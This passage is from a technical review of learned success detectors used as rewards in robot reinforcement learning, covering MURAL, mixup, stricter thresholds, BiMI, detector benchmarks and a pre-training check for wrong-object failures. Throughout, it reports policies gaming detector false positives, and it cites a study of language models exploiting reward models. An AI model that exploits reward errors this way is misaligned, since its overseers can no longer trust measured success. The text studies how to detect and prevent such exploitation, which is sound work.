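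One example added to a large dataset may appear in few training batches. With 2,048 examples in batches of 32, only one batch in 64 would contain the state in question. MURAL therefore puts this state into every batch, with a correspondingly lower weight, and gives more weight to examples near it.

On Li and colleagues' graphics card, refitting took 15 to 21 seconds per state, and MURAL's approximation took less than 0.01 seconds. They estimate that full refitting would take four to six hours for a training round with 1,000 new steps. MURAL took 39 to 74 seconds for the same round, compared with 20 to 48 seconds for an ordinary classifier.

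In other respects, MURAL works like VICE, with the policy's own states as negatives.

### How MURAL performed

Li and colleagues tested MURAL in seven simulated environments: two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robotic hand that had to move an object. Each task came with 150 success examples, and they ran each method with five random seeds. MURAL outperformed VICE and the other earlier methods in all seven environments, and did about as well as or better than a hand-written reward based on distance.

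In one of the visualized examples, VICE rewarded positions a short straight-line distance from the goal, and the policy got stuck there because the route to the goal led elsewhere. MURAL's reward in such a position falls as visits accumulate, so the policy moved on. By the end of training it had covered only about 70% of the space, so it didn't simply go everywhere.

VICE with an added bonus for new states still did worse than MURAL, so the success examples must have made MURAL's reward more informative, beyond rewarding novelty. MURAL still succeeded in most runs in a maze with shuffled coordinates, where neighbouring positions no longer had usefully similar coordinates. It did better with the original coordinates, where it could generalize. Taking a single training step without the meta-learning stage worked much worse.

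These results concern exploration more than exploitation. The classifiers received coordinates, not camera images, and for the hand they received only the object's position, so problems like a mug hidden from the camera can't arise. The paper measures true success but doesn't count false positives, and it doesn't show how the method behaves on a real robot.

### Paying less or more for the unknown

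Pessimistic ensembles and MURAL treat the same uncertainty in opposite ways. When five detectors disagree about an unfamiliar state, taking the minimum gives a reward close to the lowest score, so the policy has little reason to visit that state. MURAL gives a reward of about 0.5, which is more than a familiar failure receives, so the policy has a reason to try it. The formula that Hahami and colleagues derive becomes optimistic when the minus signs are removed. For the five disagreeing scores at an optimization strength of 5, the optimistic version gives a reward of 0.81, while the pessimistic version gives 0.42.

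Pessimism can keep the robot from discovering a real success. If all the success examples show the mug's handle pointing right, detectors may disagree about a mug on the coaster with its handle pointing left. The minimum of their scores then gives that state little reward, and a policy that could reach it more easily never learns to. Pessimism can also discourage the robot from entering unfamiliar states that it may have to pass through to reach the goal.

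Optimism deliberately sends the robot to unfamiliar states, including those where a detector is least reliable, and relies on retraining to remove the reward for false positives. In the idealized count, a policy that visited a false-positive state 100 times would collect a total reward of about 4.2 if the score fell after every visit, and 50 if it stayed at 0.5.

How fast a state's score falls in practice depends on its share of the data. MURAL scores states against a sample of 2,048 examples, half of them states the policy has visited. By the count formula, a state must appear about eight times among those 1,024 to score 0.1, so it must make up about 0.8% of everything the robot has visited. With 100,000 stored states, that is roughly 780 visits. Generalization can speed this up, since visits to similar states also count. But if the network treats every slightly different picture of the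 table as new, the policy can earn rewards indefinitely by rearranging objects.

As with VICE, the reward for a real success can also fade. The mug with its handle pointing left also scores 1/(N + 2) if the classifier doesn't connect it with the examples. Optimism leads the robot to this state, but keeping the reward from fading requires a person or a better classifier.

The choice therefore depends on whether the detector changes during training. A fixed detector such as Robometer is never updated, so a bonus for unfamiliar states would be permanent, and pessimism is safer. Pessimism also does less harm if the policy has learned from demonstrations and already succeeds sometimes, as on the drawer task. MURAL's optimism suits a robot that starts with no skill and a classifier that learns from each new attempt.

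Conservative training at one stage may not reduce reward exploitation at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models kept closer to a reference policy while training on recorded data exploited the reward more when they later trained on their own attempts. The reward came from three copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different resampling of the same data.

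## Regularizing the classifier and making the reward harder to trigger

Pessimistic ensembles need several detectors, and they help only where the detectors disagree. With a single detector, an engineer can regularize its training by adding a constraint that discourages erratic fits to the examples. The engineer can also use a stricter rule to convert scores into rewards, without changing the detector, so that fewer failures earn a reward.

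### Training on blended images

Singh and colleagues regularized their classifiers with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images. The software takes two images sᵢ and sⱼ with labels yᵢ and yⱼ, where 1 means success and 0 means failure, and computes

s̃ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ
ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

The software draws a new λ between 0 and 1 for each pair. Suppose λ is 0.7, sᵢ shows the mug on the coaster, and sⱼ shows it at the far end of the table. The blended image shows a mug on the coaster and a fainter one at the far end. Its label is 0.7, so the cross-entropy loss is smallest when the classifier outputs 0.7.

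λ comes from the Beta(α, α) distribution, and α controls how much the images mix. At α = 1 all values of λ are equally likely, so half of the blends have a λ between 0.25 and 0.75. At α = 2 that share rises to 69%, and with α near zero almost every image stays nearly unblended.

A tiny change to an image can drastically change a neural network's output, so a classifier's score may jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 while the mug moves a centimetre. The policy then gets little more guidance than from a 0/1 reward. Mixup was used to smooth the reward by training the score to change linearly as any training image is blended into another.

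A made-up case shows the effect for a classifier that receives only the mug's position. Every failure example has the mug at 0 cm and every success example has it at 30 cm, so a blend of the two at x cm has the label x/30. The table compares a classifier that learns these labels with one whose score jumps from 0.01 to 0.99 at 25 cm. Both classify the original examples correctly.

| Mug position | Score with a sharp jump | Reward log p | Score with mixup | Reward log p |
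|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| 15 cm | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 24 cm | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| 30 cm | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Moving the mug from 3 to 24 cm earns nothing with the sharp classifier, whereas with mixup every centimetre raises the reward. But with mixup, a policy that leaves the mug at 24 cm, short of the coaster, loses only 0.22 per step. Mixup also doesn't determine the score of a mug pushed past the coaster to 60 cm, because no blended example lies beyond 30 cm. That score may still be close to 1.

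Mixup suits camera images less well than positions. Blending a photograph of a mug at its starting point with one of the mug on the coaster produces a double exposure, not a photograph of the mug halfway there, so mixup never trains the classifier directly on the halfway view. Whether the score rises along the robot's actual path depends on how the network generalizes from these blended images.

Singh and colleagues tested mixup at α = 1 on their three simulated tasks while choosing the settings for their final runs. It greatly helped on door opening and on picking up the ball, and slightly reduced performance on pushing the mug. They publish no figures for this comparison and don't explain the difference. Guidance may have mattered less for the mug, where even the correct 0/1 reward was enough in some runs, while on the other two tasks it failed in most. The comparison measured task performance,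 so it doesn't show whether mixup made false positives rarer.

### Augmentation, gradient penalties and drift penalties

Image augmentation trains the classifier on randomly altered copies of each image (for example cropped, shifted or recoloured) with the label unchanged. It removes errors that come from irrelevant cues, such as the lighting in the success examples, and it reduced overfitting in Xu and Denil's imitation classifier.

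Augmentation can't add a kind of failure that is missing from the original images. Recolouring images of a mug far from the coaster, for example, doesn't produce images of a mug in front of the coaster. The wrong augmentation can even create false positives. Turning images upside down would swap a cabinet's upper and lower drawers, and strong recolouring would make a red block look green. A classifier trained on such copies would learn to ignore the difference between a success and a wrong-object failure.

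A gradient penalty, often used to train GANs, limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the image changes. The penalty is a loss term that grows with the slope of the network's raw output f, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). If the slope never exceeds K, the values of f for two images can differ by at most K times the distance between the images.

If an image of a known failure has f = −4, a score of 0.02, then any image within a distance of 4/K of it can score at most 0.5. This limit removes isolated spikes, where a slight change to an image of a failure makes the classifier score it as a success. But it also keeps the scores of near misses high. If an image of a toy lying on a towel has f = 4, a score of 0.98, and an image of the toy held just above the towel is only 0.5/K away, the near miss must score at least 0.97. The penalty also acts only at the images where it is computed, so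 it constrains the classifier little in states unlike any of them.

When a classifier learns during policy training, a drift penalty like the one in EvoHIL keeps it close to an earlier version of itself. This can stop a few wrong labels from ruining the classifier, and it can slow the loss of reward for real successes when the software labels everything the policy does as a failure. The penalty also preserves the earlier classifier's mistakes.

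The size of this effect depends on the penalty's weight. Suppose the earlier classifier scored the mug in front of the coaster at 0.95 and a person now labels that image a failure. The loss for the image is −log(1 − p) plus a weight w times the squared change in f. With w = 0.01, the score that minimizes this loss is about 0.10. With w = 0.1 it is about 0.55, so the image would still pass a threshold of 0.5. Adding more copies of the image doesn't help if the penalty applies to each copy too.

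### Precision depends on how often the policy succeeds

Stricter reward rules aim for higher precision, the share of "success" verdicts that are correct. If the policy succeeds in a share S of its attempts, and the detector accepts a share A of successes and a share B of failures, then

precision = A·S / (A·S + B·(1 − S)).

The table applies this to two invented detectors. The lenient one accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, and the strict one accepts 60% and 0.5%.

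| Policy's success rate | Lenient: precision | Lenient: true and false rewards per 1,000 attempts | Strict: precision | Strict: true and false rewards per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.9 and 50 | 11% | 0.6 and 5 |
| 2% | 27% | 18 and 49 | 71% | 12 and 4.9 |
| 10% | 67% | 90 and 45 | 93% | 60 and 4.5 |
| 50% | 95% | 450 and 25 | 99% | 300 and 2.5 |

The ratio of correct to wrong rewards is (A/B) · S/(1 − S), so the detector affects it only through A/B, which is 18 for the lenient detector and 120 for the strict one. Reaching 90% precision when 2% of attempts succeed requires an A/B of at least 441. A detector that accepts 60% of successes would then have to accept no more than one failure in 735.

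Optimization replaces ordinary failures with ones the detector accepts, so the problem can persist as the policy improves. The table seems to suggest otherwise because its figures apply to a policy that keeps failing in the same ways. Suppose half of the attempts succeed and the other half all leave the mug in front of the coaster, where the lenient detector accepts 95% of them. Its precision is then 49%, although the formula gives 95% with the original false positive rate of 5%.

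### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to raise A/B is to require a higher score. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this to filter training data for π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy. They ran the policy 50 times on a real arm for each of five kinds of task, such as opening a book or drawing a circle. They used these attempts to improve a world model, a video generator that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action, and then generated 500 imagined attempts per task. They also fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter vision-language model on the success labels from the real attempts, and it judged from 16 frames whether each imagined attempt succeeded. They then trained the policy to imitate the accepted attempts, including any false positives.

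When the model answered "yes" or "no" directly, it accepted too many failed attempts. On 40 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand, it accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures, a precision of 65%. Guo and colleagues therefore accept an attempt only if the model's probability of answering "yes" exceeds 0.8, and they report that this significantly reduced false positives on the same 40 attempts. If both rules use the same model's outputs, the higher threshold can only remove acceptances, so the seven successes that the direct answers rejected stay rejected.

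More than half of those 40 attempts were successes, which inflates the precision. The starting policy drew a complete circle in only 22% of its trials. If the direct answers had the same error rates on that task, only about 30% of the accepted attempts would be real successes.

After two rounds, the average success rate over the five tasks rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated only its own real successes. It is unknown how much the threshold contributed to this gain, because the ablations vary the amount of imagined data and the use of real attempts, not the threshold.

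A threshold also can't catch errors in the imagined videos. If a video shows a successful stack that would have collapsed on the real table, even a perfect detector will accept it. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the world model only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality. Adding the policy's own attempts, including its failures, to the training data reduced this to 1 of 20.

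Raising the threshold fails when false positives score higher than successes. If the mug in front of the coaster scores 0.95 and the mug on it scores 0.90, a threshold of 0.92 rewards only the false positive. Robometer had this problem in the drawer experiments, where its success trigger fired more often on the wrong drawer than on the right one.

### Requiring several frames to agree

Some systems give a reward only when the detector accepts several frames in a row; EvoHIL requires two. This works well against brief, random errors. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 1% of frames, independently of one another, and an unsuccessful attempt lasts 200 frames. The chance of at least one false acceptance is 87%, but the chance of two in a row is about 2%.

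Errors are rarely independent, because consecutive frames look alike. If the detector still wrongly accepts 1% of frames but repeats nine out of ten false acceptances on the next frame, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 200 frames is about 19%. Requiring two acceptances in a row lowers the chance of a false reward only to about 17%. A policy that exploits the detector makes the errors last even longer. Once the arm leaves the mug in front of the coaster and stops moving, every later frame shows the same misleading view, so requiring ten in a row would only delay the reward slightly.

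### Tuning the instruction on a few demonstrations

A vision-language model's verdict also depends on how its instruction describes success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) improve the wording automatically and leave the model's weights alone. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs only a few demonstrations of the task, with a human label showing when each one succeeded. It works as follows:

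1. The software cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive moments. A demonstration of 100 steps gives 100 clips, most of them ending before the task is complete.
2. The reward model judges every clip using the current instruction.
3. A second vision-language model receives a demonstration, the instruction and examples of wrong verdicts, and proposes a new wording.
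4. The software keeps the new wording if it improves the score below, and otherwise keeps the old one. It repeats this for 100 steps.

The score is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of successful clips that it accepts. On a simulated task in which a robot had to pick up a can and place it in a bin, the model accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips and all of the successful ones with the original instruction. With the tuned instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the successful ones, which raised the score from 0.749 to 1.007.

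With these weights, a useless instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, and a perfect instruction scores 1.01. An instruction that accepts every success but also 2% of the unfinished clips scores only 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered once it reached a reject-everything instruction. They therefore run the search ten times, using two different models to propose wordings, and keep the best result.

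The 0% false-positive rate comes from the same clips that the software used to choose the wording, which all came from just three demonstrations. The only failures in these clips are good attempts that haven't finished yet. No clip shows a robot picking up the wrong object or hiding the goal from the camera, so the tuning had no direct evidence about such states.

The chosen instructions describe the objects' appearance and positions, list visible conditions for success, and name details to ignore, such as a slight rotation. Some describe things that aren't there, including one that called a blue stick red, apparently because of how it looked against the gripper. Such wording can suit the model's perception but stop working when the scene changes, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method may overfit if visual conditions change between the demonstrations and training.

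The tuned instructions helped policies learn. With the original instruction, a simulated robot learning to fit a nut onto a peg collected more and more predicted reward without ever succeeding. On four simulated tasks, tuning raised success rates by up to 40%, and on one task the policy came close to one trained on the true reward. In the same comparison, policies trained on RoboReward's scores had no meaningful success. Re-running the search produced different wordings but similar policies.

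Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot, with three runs per method. After about 100 episodes, the policy trained with the tuned instruction had a success rate 20% higher than the one trained with the original instruction, and about the same as the one trained with a hand-written success test. All the methods also learned from demonstrations, so the policy could make progress even if the detector missed nearly a third of its successes.

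### False positives compared with no reward at all

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* tests how much strictness helps by simulating reward models with known errors, in games rather than on robots. In one of these games, Montezuma's Revenge for the Atari, a character has to cross ropes, ladders and platforms to collect a key and leave through a door. The researchers wrote instructions for each stage and read the character's position directly from the game, so the simulated reward models did not have to interpret images.

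The first simulated model was perfect, rewarding the character only for reaching each target in the right order. The second also gave small rewards anywhere within a certain radius of a target. The third ignored the order, so it rewarded later instructions before the character had carried out the earlier ones. The table shows how well agents learned to reach the exit. A novelty bonus is a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. A larger area under the learning curve means faster learning.

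| Reward in addition to the game's own | Area under the learning curve | Agents reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0% |
| Perfect model | 0.287 ± 0.048 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus | 0.550 ± 0.066 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and perfect model | 0.608 ± 0.073 | 100% |
| Novelty bonus and rewards near targets | 0.183 ± 0.187 | 73.3% |
| Novelty bonus and rewards in any order | 0.051 ± 0.116 | 16.7% |

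The novelty bonus alone, which is equivalent to a reward model that misses every success, did far better than either model with false positives. When the model also gave rewards near the targets, the character fell off cliffs more often, because a fall could pass close enough to a target to earn a reward. When the model rewarded instructions completed in any order, the character kept walking left towards the door, the last instruction, without having collected the key that opens it.

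A second experiment compared false negatives with false positives in one setting. One version dropped x% of the rewarded states. The other kept all of them and added a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives did more harm, but equal percentages may not mean equal amounts of error. If a map had 1,000 locations and ten rewarded states worth 1 each, an x of 10 would mean that the false negatives removed 1 point of true reward, while the false positives added as much as 10 points of false reward.

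The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the difference. It treats the learned reward as an estimate h of how much reward the agent can still earn from a state, and adapts an earlier bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Part of the bound is the total amount by which h underestimates the true value along the best policy's path, plus the total amount by which h overestimates it along the learned policy's path. Underestimates enlarge the bound only along the best policy's path, which doesn't depend on training, whereas overestimates can enlarge it more as training continues, because the learned policy moves towards the states where h is too high.

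### BiMI, a reward that pays once

The paper then tests rewards from real vision-language models. These models convert the agent's recent behaviour and the instruction into vectors (lists of numbers). The reward increases with the vectors' cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. This similarity often reflects shared words and scenes, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" get similar vectors, and so do a task and its first half. The scores stayed high when the researchers reversed videos, negated instructions or cut off part of a task.

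Fine-tuning didn't prevent this, even though the training data included such altered pairs as examples of failure. On held-out data from Crafter, a survival game, 98% of the best models' "success" judgments were correct, yet agents trained with these models as the reward learned poorly. The paper attributes this to states outside the training data. However, the detectors may not fully explain the poor learning, because the paper also acknowledges that its fixed list of instructions hindered the agents, for example by not covering what to do when a zombie attacks.

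The proposed remedy, BiMI (short for binary mutual information), replaces the similarity score c with

r = max(1[c ≥ t] − m, 0).

The bracket is 1 if the score reaches a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The researchers set t so that at least 90% of known matches between behaviour and instruction are accepted. This limits false negatives but doesn't directly limit false positives, which depend on the scores that failures receive. In the grid-world game Minigrid, only about 70% of accepted test pairs were correct.

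BiMI gives one reward per instruction and then moves on to the next. The earlier methods kept giving rewards at every step until the total for an instruction reached a cap of 2, so an agent could collect more by staying in a state that triggered a false positive. But a false positive in BiMI still advances the agent to the next instruction before it has carried out the current one.

The number m is the share of steps at which the previous version of the policy met the threshold for that instruction. If "climb the ladder" triggers at 30% of steps, its reward falls to 0.7. A false positive that triggers at 1% of steps still earns 0.99, so the penalty has little effect until the error is already common.

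The table gives the average scores for one of the paper's two reward models, Pixl2R, which judges only the latest frame. Each score combines the success rates on all subtasks, and higher is better.

| Reward in addition to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
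| Pixl2R, one-time binary reward without m | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid, and in Montezuma's Revenge it left very little reward for falling off cliffs. The gains were smaller compared with agents that had no learned reward. In Minigrid, BiMI with the novelty bonus did about as well as the bonus alone, and in Crafter every learned reward made the agent worse. The combination clearly beat the bonus only in Montezuma's Revenge, by about 50%. Adding m lowered the score in Crafter because survival there requires repeating the same actions, such as drinking water, and m reduces the reward for frequent successes whether they are real or false.

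### What strictness costs

In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI without the novelty bonus improved the score by only 14%. The paper attributes the small gain to BiMI's less frequent rewards, which remove false positives but leave the agent with little to learn from.

If detectors reject successes at random and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the lenient detector from the earlier table gives a true reward about once in 1,100 attempts and the strict one about once in 1,700. Learning may take about 50% longer with the strict detector, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a tenth as many false rewards. But a real robot may not be able to make 1,700 attempts, and until it earns a reward, it has no sign that it is getting closer.

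Systematic rejection can do much more harm, because if the detector always rejects the only kind of success the arm can reach, more attempts won't produce a reward. Thresholds also discard the differences between failures. Under a threshold of 0.8, a near miss scored 0.75 and a hopeless attempt scored 0.05 both earn 0, so the policy loses the guidance that mixup is meant to provide. SOLE-R1's conservative scores had a similar effect.

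Strict reward rules suit policies that already succeed sometimes. A policy that starts with demonstrations, as in Demo2Reward, can learn from occasional rewards, but one that starts with random movements needs other guidance, such as a novelty bonus.

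## Testing a detector on the policy's own failures and giving it better evidence

How well a strict reward rule works depends on how often the detector accepts the policy's failures, which can only be found by testing. Most published tests use a fixed set of recordings from other robots and other policies.

### Results on fixed tests

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, collected 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources and kept each source's success or failure label. About three-quarters of the failures happened by accident while a policy or a person was controlling the robot. They then asked 13 vision-language models to judge every attempt. The table gives the balanced accuracy of six of the models, where 0.50 is chance.

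| Detector | Type | Average over 13 sources | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Trained on robot failures | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Trained on robot data | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Trained on robot failures | 0.51 | 0.50 |

None of the 13 detectors exceeded 0.60 on the assembly recordings, in which an operator steers an arm to fit parts into a board. With 124 recordings, the standard error is about 0.04, so most of these scores are indistinguishable from chance. In separate runs, Gemma scored 0.61 on the same recordings, and 0.65 when the researchers blacked out everything outside the relevant region.

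Five of the detectors were specially trained to judge robot attempts. All five scored below the general models they started from, by under half a point for two of them and almost 9 points for the worst. RoboFAC-7B shows how a weak detector can have a good published score. Its paper reports 80.6% accuracy on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample of the same data, it labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. A policy couldn't exploit such a detector, but it could hardly learn from it either.

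The stronger general models tend to make the opposite error and miss failures. Gemini 3 Flash recognized only 12 of 30 scripted kitchen failures. In one of the 30, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's written reasoning described the apple as being in the bowl. In an informal inspection, mostly of Gemma, Navasardyan and colleagues found that models usually detect a wrong object but often miss a slipped grasp or a part that isn't fully inserted. The pattern may differ for other models.

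The 13 models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026, but *RoboJev* tests some of those. The RoboJev model has 27 billion parameters, and its developer fine-tuned it on 52,598 recorded episodes. On 268 attempts with the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in its training data, RoboJev reached 95.2% balanced accuracy and an AUROC of 0.993. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, reached 93.3% and 0.987 from fewer images.

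On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots not in its robot training data, RoboJev fell to 78.2% and 0.890. The model it started from scored slightly higher, with 79.4% and 0.900, and GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% and 0.862. The developer had inspected the test sets while building the detector, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

### Why a high score doesn't predict the result of training

A high AUROC can hide a few high-scoring failures, as it did on the drawer task. Suppose six of the 129 failures behind the AUROC of 0.965 in *TOPReward* each outscored three-quarters of the successes, and the rest scored below every success. The AUROC would still be 0.965, because the six are less than 5% of the failures. A policy that could reliably reproduce one of the six would get a higher reward than it would for most real successes.

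The figure also changes with the test set. Robometer's success output has an AUROC of 0.930 on the same attempts but 0.777 on RoboJev's SO-101 set, although both sets come from the same family of low-cost arms.

Neither detector has faced the harder test of online training. *RoboJev* includes software for using its score as a reward but does not measure the effect on a policy, and it warns that a controller could exploit errors in the reward or end an attempt too early. *TOPReward* used its scores only to weight recorded demonstrations. The researchers collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and gave steps where the score rose up to twice the normal weight. Over ten trials per task, partial success was 40.7 points out of a possible 60, compared with 28.7 for unweighted imitation. This shows that the scores carry useful information, but the policy only imitated recorded movements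 and never searched for states that the model overrates.

### A check on the starting policy

Luo and colleagues propose a test that uses the failures of the policy that is about to be trained. It has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation set.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, without using the detector.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
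4. Compare the average reward of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If the wrong-object failures score higher, flag the reward.

The last step applies the earlier rule for weak optimization. The comparison group consisted of all attempts on the drawer task and successful stacks on a cube-stacking task.

The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In simulation, the software can label the attempts from the objects' positions. On a real robot, a person can label a few hundred videos.

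Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. The table gives the average rewards before training and the rate of wrong-object failures before and after. The last two rows use the re-rendered reward, a repair described below.

| Setting | Reward | Wrong-object failures | Comparison group | Flagged | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
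| Drawer, demonstrations only | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Robometer's own recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, warm start | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, target in upper position, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in lower position, near-red decoy | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
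| Stacking, target in upper position, near-red and blue decoys | Robometer | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Drawer, demonstrations only | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target in upper position, near-red decoy | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct. Training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome in all five flagged settings and in none of the other four. The researchers made seven of the predictions before training and the two for Robometer on the drawers afterwards. Seven coin-flip guesses would all be correct once in 128 tries on average, but the settings share tasks, starting policies and reward models, so they amount to fewer than seven independent tests.

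### The stacking experiments

In the stacking task, a simulated arm must put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, is either blue or almost the same red as the target. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose cubes by position. In one scene, it took 74% of its stacked cubes from the upper position, and 78% after the researchers swapped the positions of the target and the red decoy.

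Robometer also had a preference for position. The table gives its average score for each kind of stack with the near-red decoy.

| Position the cube came from | Target stacked | Decoy stacked |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Lower | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Taking a cube from the lower position raised the detector's score by at least 0.15, while stacking the target cube raised it by only 0.03 to 0.06. The policy could therefore score higher by taking the lower cube, whether it was the target or the decoy. When the decoy was in the lower position, three training runs raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. When the target was there, three runs eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success to 88%. Training on the true outcome eliminated them in both arrangements.

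In the remaining arrangement, the decoy was always in the lower position but was sometimes blue, and Robometer scored a stacked blue decoy at only 0.17. Averaged over both colours, the lower position was no longer the better choice, so the researchers predicted that the policy would learn to take the upper cube, and it did. Applying the rule to the near-red attempts alone would have given the wrong prediction, because the decoy scored 0.67 in those attempts and the target 0.55. The check has to account for the policy making the same choice across different situations.

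### What the check can miss

Choosing the wrong comparison group can reverse the conclusion. If Luo and colleagues had compared wrong-object stacks with all stacking attempts, they would have flagged both of the harmless Robometer arrangements. If they had compared wrong-drawer failures with successes, they would have cleared Robometer for the policy trained only on demonstrations, since 0.61 is below 0.64. Swapping objects and rerunning the starting policy can reveal which choices compete. An engineer who can't tell could treat a flag under either comparison as a warning, which in these nine settings would have caught every harmful case and raised two false alarms.

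The check also covers only failures that the starting policy produces and somebody has thought to label. A failure that occurs in 1% of attempts has about a 30% chance of not appearing in a sample of 120 attempts, and less than a 1% chance of not appearing in a sample of 512. Averages can also mislead when a few attempts have very high scores, as in the earlier example of the mug and the camera angle.

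The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the demonstrations-only policy trained with Robometer, reweighting the starting attempts gave an estimated increase of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the measured increase was 10.2 points. The researchers based this estimate on the reward gain that training reached, which an engineer wouldn't know beforehand.

### When the check flags a reward

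Stopping early didn't help on the drawers, so the reward has to change. Luo and colleagues tried subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction. This lowered the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures from 0.58 to 0.19, because naming the top drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the middle one.

A small classifier worked better. They trained it on 384 attempts, using true outcomes from the simulator as labels; 288 of the attempts came from policies in earlier training experiments. It scored the warm-start policy's wrong-object failures at 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for all attempts, so the check predicted that training would not amplify them. Six training runs raised success by 15.8 ± 3.6 points and changed wrong-object failures by −1.2 ± 2.6. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's worked no better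 than using the classifier's score alone.

Like VICE's classifier, this one learned from failures that policies had produced, but every label was correct. Anyone using it on a real robot would have to supply correct labels for each new task.

### Auditing attempts during training

A policy can learn behaviour during training that it never showed in the check, so Luo and colleagues recommend continuing to measure outcomes independently of the reward. An engineer could regularly pick recent attempts at random and have a person or a sensor determine what happened in each. The evidence should come from somewhere other than the detector's camera, which can mislead a person too. On the real cabinet, for example, the engineer could measure how far each drawer opened.

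A random sample of attempts can be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs, while a sample of the highest-scoring attempts cannot. The random sample has to be fairly large. Suppose wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 25%, as they did on the drawers. With 50 attempts before and 50 after, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so an 11-point rise could easily be chance. With 200 each, the standard error is about 4 points, and the rise is unlikely to be chance. Auditing 200 attempts means labelling about 4% of a 5,040-attempt training run.

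The clearest warning sign is a growing gap between the share of attempts the detector accepts and the share that truly succeed. In the earlier example with a single false-positive state, this gap grew from 1 point at the start to 16 points at an optimization strength of 5, even though the true success rate was still rising steeply.

Precision alone can hide an increase in the failures a detector accepts. In the warm-start drawer runs, successes rose from 23.0% to 31.4% of attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 16.6% to 20.4%. A detector that accepted exactly these two outcomes would have had a precision of 58% before training and 61% after. The audit should therefore track each kind of failure as a share of all attempts.

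The detector's average score is even less informative. On the warm-start drawers, it rose by 0.061 with Robometer as the reward and by 0.056 with the simulator's completion signal, but only training with Robometer increased wrong-object failures.

LIV's average score even moved in the wrong direction. LIV is an older model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. In one stacking run with the blue decoy, training selected among 24 fixed noise sequences, and the researchers evaluated each policy on 64 attempts.

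| Policy | Average LIV score | Successes | Wrong-object stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.1700 | 20 | 21 |
| Trained on LIV | −0.1631 | 6 | 46 |
| Trained on the true outcome | −0.1784 | 63 | 0 |

The policy that solved the task had the lowest score. In three further runs, LIV's score also rose when training made the robot worse and fell when training made it better.

### Showing the detector the relevant part of the scene

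Some remedies leave the detector unchanged and give it better images. Navasardyan and colleagues prompted Gemini 3 Flash, without giving it the outcome, to mark the region of the image that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. They then cropped the fixed camera views to this region and had the same model judge success from the crops.

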